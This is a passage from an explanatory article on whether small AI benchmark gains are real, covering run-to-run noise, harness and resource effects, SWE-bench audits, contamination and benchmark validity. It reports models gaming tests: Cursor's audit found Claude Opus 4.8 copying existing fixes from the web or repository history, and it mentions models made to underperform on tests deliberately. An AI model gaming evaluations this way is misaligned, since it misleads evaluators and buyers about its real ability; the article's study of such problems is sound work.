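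With still more resources, the tasks became easier. Between the threefold setting and no limit, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only another 1.6, so avoiding crashes can explain less than half of the rise. Agents were now also succeeding with methods that need a lot of memory. For example, in a task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, some AI models start by installing Python's usual data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs less memory, so the limit can change which model scores higher.

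The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic gave 227 of these tasks up to five times the baseline memory, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. That is still almost twice the median margin by which new records beat old ones on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead under 3 points until both setups are documented and matched. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the company tested it rigorously only on its own models. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted the method behind it. For version 4.0 they ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the results, including a time limit of eight hours for every task. They also now change the first digit of the version number whenever the tasks or resources change, so that developers know they have to run their models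 again.

### Harnesses, providers and prompts

In a newsletter on why scores are hard to compare, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed the SWE-bench Verified score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

For open models, which many companies host, the choice of provider can matter as much. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Some providers cut answers short, others rejected requests, and one did not apply the setting for how much the model should reason. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in its published scores, so a careful tester would see smaller differences between providers. Scores are most in demand for new models, and providers had more trouble with a newer model than with an established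 one.

Prompts mattered less on this test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and temperatures, but the test has so few questions that the score varied about as much between runs with the same settings.

The same doubt applies to harnesses, because most comparisons use one run of each. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and compared the effect of switching harnesses with that of a rerun. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and switching harnesses also changed 13%. Switching models changed 26%. No harness was best throughout. A single run can mislead. On the 445 easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first-run scores differed by at most 0.2 points between harnesses, but when Liu and Han repeated the test, two of the harnesses were 3.4 points apart, a statistically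 significant gap.

Some harness effects were too large to be luck. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode harness than in the other two, probably because OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Thirty-four attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. But on the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the other harnesses.

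The 11- and 15-point differences are the largest Epoch AI found, and they probably reflect badly matched pairs more than good harnesses in general. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Mature, properly connected harnesses more often differ by a few points or less.

### Mathematics tests with 30 questions

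Reruns matter most on very small benchmarks. Developers of reasoning models often report scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on this test and two others, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random choices. They put the standard deviation between runs at 5 to 15 points. The upper end looks too high, since chance in the answers cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points on 30 questions, and most of the standard deviations for AIME in their final results are between 3 and 7 points. Even a standard deviation of 3 points is large compared with a claimed gain of 5 points.

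Hardware added more variation, with the same model's score differing by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied only the type and number of processors and the batch size, at temperature zero, and found a standard deviation of up to 9 points on the same 30 questions. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format removed nearly all of this variation.

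Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published improvements, averaging scores over ten random seeds. Open-RS's developers had reported that their three small models gained 10 to 15 points over the model they started from. In the retest, the three scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the AIME, and the starting model scored 28.7%. But DeepScaleR, built on the same base, reached 37.0% and kept its lead on the 2025 questions. OpenThinker2 scored 53.0%, against 12.3% for its starting model. These larger gains were real, and a single run would have been enough to detect OpenThinker2's.

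They recommended at least ten seeds for such tests, and some later papers have moved in that direction. *TGRL* (2026) repeats its main comparisons with five seeds, averaging 16 answers per question, and reports standard deviations of typically 1 to 4 points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averages 32 answers, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1 point on the AIME, and treats any difference of a point or less as noise.

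Claims about a training method need a further check because training also involves chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a model repeatedly with the same recipe and data but new seeds. The scores varied about twice as much as expected from sampling error. A researcher who claims that one recipe beats another has to account for this variation, although a buyer can ignore it because they get one finished model.

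### What it takes to believe a 2-point lead

Suppose a developer reports that, in one run each on SWE-bench Verified, its new model scored 81% and a rival scored 79%, a lead of ten tasks.

The setups come first, because rerunning an unfair comparison only repeats the unfairness. The developer should state, for both models:

- the harness and its version, with the prompt and tools
- the limits on memory, time and tokens, and whether the agent could reach the internet, where the fixes are posted
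- the provider, the temperature and the reasoning setting
- which tasks it left out, and how it counted crashes
- how many attempts each model had at a task, and how many full runs the score averages.

Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified includes a dated list of changes and explains why leaving out 16 tasks hardly matters. Doing so would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The number of attempts can matter far more. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt, but 52.9% when a task counted as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

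If the setups match, the next step is to run both models again. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Two runs of the same model would then differ by 2 points or more about one time in three. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead:

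| Standard deviation between runs | Real lead of 1 point | Real lead of 2 points | Real lead of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (lowest observed) | 8 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 1.5 points (median) | 36 runs | 9 runs | 2 runs |
| 1.8 points (highest observed) | 51 runs | 13 runs | 3 runs |

The middle row probably overstates how many runs are needed for models that score around 80%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's result changed on about 7% of tasks between runs, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points. Four runs of each model would then be enough to detect a 2-point lead, and 13 would be enough for a 1-point lead.

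These runs can establish that the new model is better at these 500 tasks, but they don't remove the luck in which tasks were chosen. For two unrelated models scoring near 80%, a rough calculation from the figures above suggests that a standard error of about 1.3 points would remain however often the developer repeated the test. A 2-point lead would therefore still not be statistically significant evidence that one model is better at fixing bugs in general. Closely related models are easier to separate. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model and found that the choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much error as the randomness in the answers, so repeated runs could settle whether a small update improved a model.

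If each developer used its own harness, someone should test both models in both harnesses. A lead that appears in only one harness depends on the combination of model and harness.

### Buyers use the harness too

A good argument against isolating the model is that nobody uses a model by itself. A company that pays for a coding agent gets the model and the harness together, and benefits if the harness helps the agent solve more tasks. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed how a harness shortens old material and responds when the agent gets stuck. When the model had little room for its working text, the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Lewis concludes that evaluations should test the model and harness as one system.

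In Epoch AI's view, a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but finding out what the best available system can do requires a leading product such as Claude Code. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, takes the first approach, running every model in one plain command-line harness.

The reply is right about harnesses if customers get the same harness that was used in the test. It doesn't cover a lucky run, and it covers high memory limits only for buyers whose own computers allow as much memory. Lewis's gain also depends on the conditions. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports that shortening old material does almost nothing when the model has plenty of room for it.

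A buyer choosing a harness should look at cost as well as the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Liu and Han had GLM-5.3-Flash attempt the 45 hard tasks twice in each harness. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

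## Audits and fresh tests: whether a gain survives new questions

Researchers can find faulty tasks and memorised answers by inspecting a benchmark's tasks or writing new ones. Rerunning the benchmark does not expose these problems, because they affect every run in the same way. Researchers have used both methods, and the best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task coding benchmark from the earlier examples.

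OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon treated it as the standard measure of coding ability. Progress then slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the last hundred tasks were too hard for the models or whether the tasks themselves were flawed. In February 2026 it stopped reporting its own scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

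### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or person.

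Most of the faults were in the hidden checks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the checks required details that a correct fix need not have. In one task, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs ignored the types that programmers had written beside their variables. The original developers' fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and the checks load that function by name. The name does not appear in the bug report, so a working fix that calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the checks covered behaviour that was missing from the description. One of these tasks came from a change that repaired three bugs in a mathematics library, and the checks test for all three although the description covers only one.

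Since 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, the highest score that a model could fairly reach is about

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The top score was already within three points of that ceiling. But the ceiling is not firm, because OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%.

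Suppose that those 31 are among the 82 and that a model scores 80%, which is 400 tasks. It has then solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%, and has 49 left. A model that was better at programming could still have gained several points without having seen the answers. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell such a gain from one that came from exposure to the answers, because the company did not publish which tasks it judged flawed. It also did not report how many of the 31 the earlier record-holders had solved, so the share of the six-point rise that came from exposure is unknown.

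OpenAI chose the audited tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. The 82 bad tasks are still 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, given on its page about SWE-bench Verified. The audit was also poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, checks so weak that a wrong fix passes, because o3 would have passed most of those tasks every time and they would never have reached the reviewers.

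### Answers in the training data

GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one of the 31 tasks suggests how it passed. The checks required an option that the description did not mention, and the model recalled the option and roughly which later release of the software had introduced it.

To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could try different approaches over 15 turns, while another model judged whether the replies contained details that were not in the prompts. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the developers' fix or specifics of the bug report word for word.

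This is good evidence that all three companies' models had trained on some of the answers, but weaker evidence of how that affected their scores. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were affected, and a model that recalls a fix under persistent questioning might have solved the bug without having seen the fix. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but not how much more likely. Its conclusion that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark is most convincing for the last few points, where the tasks that could be solved fairly were running out.

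Older coding benchmarks have the same problem. Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited by Ganhotra, found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between tasks that closely resembled a model's training data and tasks that did not. Part of such a gap probably comes from ordinary practice, since common kinds of problem appear often in training data and are also easier.

### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers move to *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder benchmark that Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) introduced at the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs, its research arm, lists 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases. The 731 public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. The designers hoped that these licences would deter companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the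 private code of 18 companies. When OpenAI asked the three models the same kinds of questions about Pro, they recalled much less of it than of Verified, and none produced a complete fix word for word.

The top score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden check required two. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark without naming a replacement.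 The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the announcement coincided with the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Here, unlike on Verified, the top score is higher than a model could get by passing every sound task and no others. A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but the first review left only 531 sound ones and the second, by engineers, left 482. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Weak checks can explain some of these passes, since they were the main reason the reviewers classed 30 tasks (69 in the second review) as broken. That still leaves about 26 to 36 tasks that the model passed despite a fault that should have stopped it. It may have guessed what the checks required, remembered the fix or looked it up.

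Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had an AI auditor read the full record of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had found the existing fix, usually on the public web and sometimes in the project's later history, which came with the test files. Cursor then removed that history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the models again. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in other programming languages.

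| Model | Pro, usual setup | Pro, strict setup | Multilingual, usual setup | Multilingual, strict setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | less than 1 point lower | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On Multilingual, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0. The newer model was better, but by less than half as much as its score suggested. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and setting that Cursor listed.

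The 63% overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on looking up fixes. Without the looked-up fixes, it solved only about 32% of Pro, yet it scored 73.0% once it could no longer look anything up. It could evidently solve most of the tasks it had looked up, or had seen them in training. Some of the 14-point drop may also come from losing online documentation, which programmers normally consult. Cursor has a stake in the results because it promotes its own private benchmark, but the largest drop it published was for its own model. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their test files, and Cursor's copies predated that change.

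The independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026, after finding that some models copied solutions. The Decoder reports that the substitute test changed the order at the top, with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rising from 65 to 76 points and overtaking Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Pro is still used, but its scores for the newest models get little independent checking. According to *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by the vendor Morph, Scale's standardised leaderboard had no entry in mid-September for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or several other recent models, so any public-set scores for them came from their developers.

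### New photographs for ImageNet

Researchers worried about tests becoming unreliable long before language models, but for a different reason. In theory, a test set gives an unbiased score only if developers built the model without looking at the test set. If they try a hundred changes and keep the ones that raise the score, some of those changes will suit only these particular tasks, which is another case of the winner's curse. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. Moritz Hardt writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that statistics "prescribed locking test sets in a vault", while researchers put them on the internet for everyone. More than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, a small set of images.

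In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to measure how much accuracy models lose on new images. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website and period as the originals and hired crowd workers to confirm the labels under nearly the same instructions. Every model scored lower on the new photographs. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% with one guess per photograph. With five guesses, it fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equivalent to about five years of progress.

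The order of the models hardly changed, though, and a straight line predicts the new scores well:

$$\text{new score} = 1.11 \times \text{old score} - 20.2$$

A model that scored 80% on the old photographs would get about 68.6% on the new ones, and a model that scored 70% would get 57.5%, so the 10-point lead becomes 11.1 points. This is hard to reconcile with adaptive overfitting. Later models had benefited from the most tuning on the old photographs and should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the early ones. The pattern was stronger on CIFAR-10, where each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 additional points on the new one.

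The likelier explanation is that the new photographs were harder. Recht and colleagues knew what share of the workers had matched each photograph to its label. When they chose the photographs that workers recognised most readily, the average score was 2 points higher than on the original set. When they matched the original set's recognition rates as closely as they could, it was 12 points lower. Both collections had correct labels and came from the same pool, so the 14-point difference came from a choice that few readers of a leaderboard would hear about.

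The experiment leaves open the possibility that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount. It also doesn't show that small gains hold up on new photographs. The model in first place on the old photographs led the one in fourth by 0.4 points. On the new photographs both scored 72.2%, and the fourth-placed model came first. The ranking held across the whole field, where scores ranged from 21% to 83%, but not near the top, where models were a fraction of a point apart.

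It is still unclear why ten years of reuse did so little harm. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly act on new record scores and so learn little from each test, or that image models are too similar for one to suit the test set by chance. Their data did not favour either explanation.

### New arithmetic problems

The closest equivalent for language models is GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 word problems without AI help in the style of GSM8k, a popular benchmark from 2021. They checked more carefully than most that the new problems were no harder. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two language models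 that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the day lost almost nothing. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse. The largest Mistral model was an exception, though it seems unlikely that the company had kept the old answers out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has seen the test. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

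Memorisation accounts for only part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to drop more, but the correlation was modest. The Llemma models had a few of the test problems in their training data, yet their scores fell very little. Math-Shepherd's score fell a great deal, though it showed no sign of having memorised the problems. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or kept whichever version scored best on the old test.

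GSM1k supports a weaker claim than the ImageNet study, though the two are sometimes cited together as proof that rankings survive new questions. Strong models stayed ahead of weak ones, but some models lost more than others, and a model that loses 8 points can fall behind a rival that had scored 5 points less. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems.

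### Do rankings still hold?

Hardt argues that a benchmark's contribution to science is its ranking of models, and that the scores mean little outside the test. Besides the ImageNet replication, he cites an experiment with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that its makers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

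In all of this work, the competing models had the same training images, so a difference in score reflected a difference in method. Developers of language models, however, choose their own training data, and a developer can include a large amount of material resembling a benchmark without including the test questions.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested how much this matters with 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks they calculated Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings:

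$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking models, averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better roughly 24% of the time. When every model was given the same extra training on each benchmark's practice questions before being tested on it, the average τ rose to 0.76, which cut the disagreements to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and τ between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that needs no practice questions and also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

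So Hardt's claim holds for language models mainly when someone has equalised their preparation, which launch announcements never do. Even the 12% may make the method look better than it would on two rival flagships, which are much closer to each other. The models tested ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models that differ so much in size are easy to rank.

It is also reasonable to object to equalising at all, because a company that wants to use a model as it comes has no reason to discount practice that made the model better at the company's work. The three researchers accept this and recommend their method for people who plan to train a model further. Everyone else needs to know whether the practice helps beyond the benchmark, which a fresh test can show without extra training.

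### Private tasks, renewed tasks and audit trails

Keeping tasks secret is the most direct protection. When Zhang and colleagues built GSM1k, they withheld the problems but promised to publish them by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. To test a commercial model, they still had to send the problems to its developer's servers, so they held a few back in case of a leak.

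Good private tasks are scarce. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks built on code that the firm licensed from real companies. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. The firm's eight attempts per task with each model and harness, 640 in all, don't make up for having so few tasks, and the standard error could easily be 10 points. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Independent engineers can check the `get_annotation` fault because the task is public, but they can't check the internal coding benchmark on which, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI reported a rise from 68.5% for GPT-5.4 to 73.1% for GPT-5.5.

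Another approach is to keep replacing the tasks. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each of its programming problems appeared, so a tester can use only those that are newer than a model's training data. This takes continual work, and many new problems have to be discarded. The GSM1k team collected 2,108 problems to get 1,205 usable ones. Putting new numbers into old problems is easier, but it tests only a small part of what a model might be asked to do. Scores on new tasks also can't be compared directly with scores on old ones. If a detail of photograph selection can move results by 14 points, a developer who wants to measure a one-point gain has to test both last year's model and this year's on the new tasks.

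Some researchers have proposed having people write tasks that the current best model fails, training the next model on those tasks, and repeating the process. Hardt's group has proved that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail. Alongside the score, its maintainers would publish what reviewers found and removed, which unstated requirements the checks enforce, how they tested for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner part of the benchmark. The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. Stanford's AIMS lab has already released the individual results of 134 systems on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. If OpenAI added its list of flawed tasks, anyone could recalculate the leaderboard without those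 tasks in minutes and see which of the late records still stand.

Reviewing is the most labor-intensive part of an audit. Five engineers reviewed each of Pro's 286 suspicious tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews, and the audit of Verified needed at least 828. AI agents are reducing this work. In the Pro audit, the categories they assigned overlapped with the engineers' judgments in 74% of cases, although they missed many of the weak checks. Publishing an audit also carries a risk, because a public list of hidden requirements can end up in the next model's training data.

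## Reviews of benchmark design: what "capability" is taken to mean

A gain can hold up in reruns, audits and fresh tests and still be weak evidence of the ability the benchmark is named after. Suppose a model taking a test of "reasoning" has to work out how many packs of pens Ana must buy if she needs 30 pens and the shop sells them in packs of 12. To get credit, the model must read the problem, divide 30 by 12, know that shops don't sell half a pack, and write the answer in a form the grading program accepts. Many programs accept only an exact match, so a model that replies "three packs" instead of "3" may get no credit. Another model may get the task right because it remembers a nearly identical one.

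Suppose a new version of a model scores one point higher because its developer trained it to reply with only a number. It will score higher in every rerun and on newly written problems, although it reasons no better than before.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. They needed the idea because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly, only people's answers to test questions.

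### Tests with the same name

Researchers can check a benchmark by comparing its ranking of models with the ranking from another test of the same ability. The two rankings often differ. In the experiment by Hardt's group with 61 open models, the two mathematics benchmarks ranked more than a fifth of model pairs in opposite orders until the researchers gave all the models the same preparation.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) grouped 56 benchmarks by the ability their makers named, such as reasoning, knowledge, lack of bias or refusal of harmful requests. They then compared how the benchmarks ranked 53 models, both within and between groups.

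The researchers first had to drop eight benchmarks. On four, the models' scores were too close together to give a useful ranking. On the other four, the rankings barely matched those from HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford. The average correlation on these four was 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.74 on the other ten benchmarks that both groups had used. The likely cause was formatting. All four benchmarks required a free-form answer to match the official one exactly, as in the example with the pens, and HELM's prompts include worked examples that show a model what an answer should look like, while the new study's prompts did not. Only three models appear in both datasets, so the exact correlations mean little.

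Among the remaining 48, benchmarks for the same capability mostly ranked the models alike, but safety benchmarks did not. Scores on two tests of bias, or on two tests of refusal, often had a correlation that was near zero or negative. Because "bias" may cover several unrelated things, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are badly made.

Scores on the reasoning benchmarks correlated with scores on the knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as they did with one another. This is probably partly because the models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. A very large model beats a very small one at almost everything, and the analysis did not remove this general difference. Shoe size would predict vocabulary for a similar reason in a group of children aged four to fourteen. The result therefore doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in language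 models, but it does make a higher "reasoning" score poor evidence of better reasoning in particular.

A benchmark's scoring method often mattered more than the ability it was named for. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to give similar results, whatever they were supposed to test.

BBQ, a common test of social bias, shows how a benchmark's label can mislead. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Rankings of models by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks better than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model, and it could rise by several points while the model's prejudices stayed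 the same.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

The largest survey of how researchers design these tests is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers and accepted 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was for, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its makers concluded.

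Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure. But the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions contested (for example, "harmlessness"). So only about 41% of all the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence or argument that the benchmark measured the right thing. Only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. The usual standard error assumes randomly drawn tasks, but only 17.1% of the papers used random sampling for even some of their tasks.

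Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the ability, and say what the definition leaves out
- measure only that ability, for example by testing separately whether models can handle the answer format
- choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability
- explain the drawbacks of any reused material
- check for contamination and keep some tasks private
- report uncertainty and use statistical tests
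- study the mistakes that models make
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

The AIME, the American mathematics competition, illustrates the advice about choosing tasks. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with large numbers. Studying mistakes is useful because it shows which improvements would raise the score. If most failures on a reasoning test come from misread tables, the next few points will probably come from better table reading.

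The review has some weaknesses. Its figures that rest on judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, are approximate, because when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample ends in 2024, leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as a famous one.

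*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it cites the review to argue that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack evidence of construct validity. The experts recorded only what the papers reported, and a test can measure an ability well even if its makers never argued that it does. Anyone with the results for each task can calculate missing error bars later. A missing definition is harder to supply, since nobody can say whether the tasks cover an ability that the makers didn't describe.

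In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the flaws of benchmarks. They started from well-cited papers, then searched the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. More than half of the publications date from 2023 or later. The team sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation of data, weak construct validity, misaligned incentives and the gaming of results. Some of the newer papers describe models that developers can program to deliberately do badly on a test, and safety benchmarks whose scores mostly follow general capability.

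Because Eriksson and colleagues selected papers for being critical, their review can show which faults researchers have found but not how common those faults are. They also point out that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help to decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, a classification that brings extra duties for providers. A poorly defined test could therefore put a model in the wrong legal category.

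### Who writes the tests, and who reports them

The benchmarks in Bean's review come from conference papers and are not necessarily the ones the public hears about. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231 in total.

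Of the people who wrote these benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. The industry share was 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025 and 64.5% for those that Western developers used. Developers had fully or partly written 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

Companies reported few of the same benchmarks. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one model's announcement. Even the most popular, the 2025 AIME, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Some of this difference is natural, because a model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code. But a reader comparing two new models from their announcements will often find few scores in common.

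Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks include mathematics, while three test coding. Developers describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning" or agent skills, and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence" between releases. One company can therefore present a one-point gain on LiveCodeBench as progress in reasoning, while another presents it as progress in coding.

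Baack and colleagues also read the papers behind five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. All five papers distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. This fits the finding that the two kinds of test rank models very similarly. The tests also cover a narrower range of subjects than their names suggest. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, is 90% chemistry and physics, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, is 41% mathematics.

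Criticism seems to have little effect on which tests developers use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the test came after that report. The study that counted these mentions covers only announcements, and developers publish other results in technical documents, so it describes how they present their models more than how they test them.

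### Four meanings of capability

When a developer writes that a new model is "more capable", readers can understand that in at least four ways. How much a one-point gain matters depends on which meaning they choose.

In the narrowest sense, capability is performance on a particular test under stated conditions. A one-point gain on SWE-bench Verified means five more tasks solved, and whether that gain is real is a purely statistical question. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as a generally valid test in this sense, but they ask for more care when people go from claims about "math problems" to claims about "logical reasoning".

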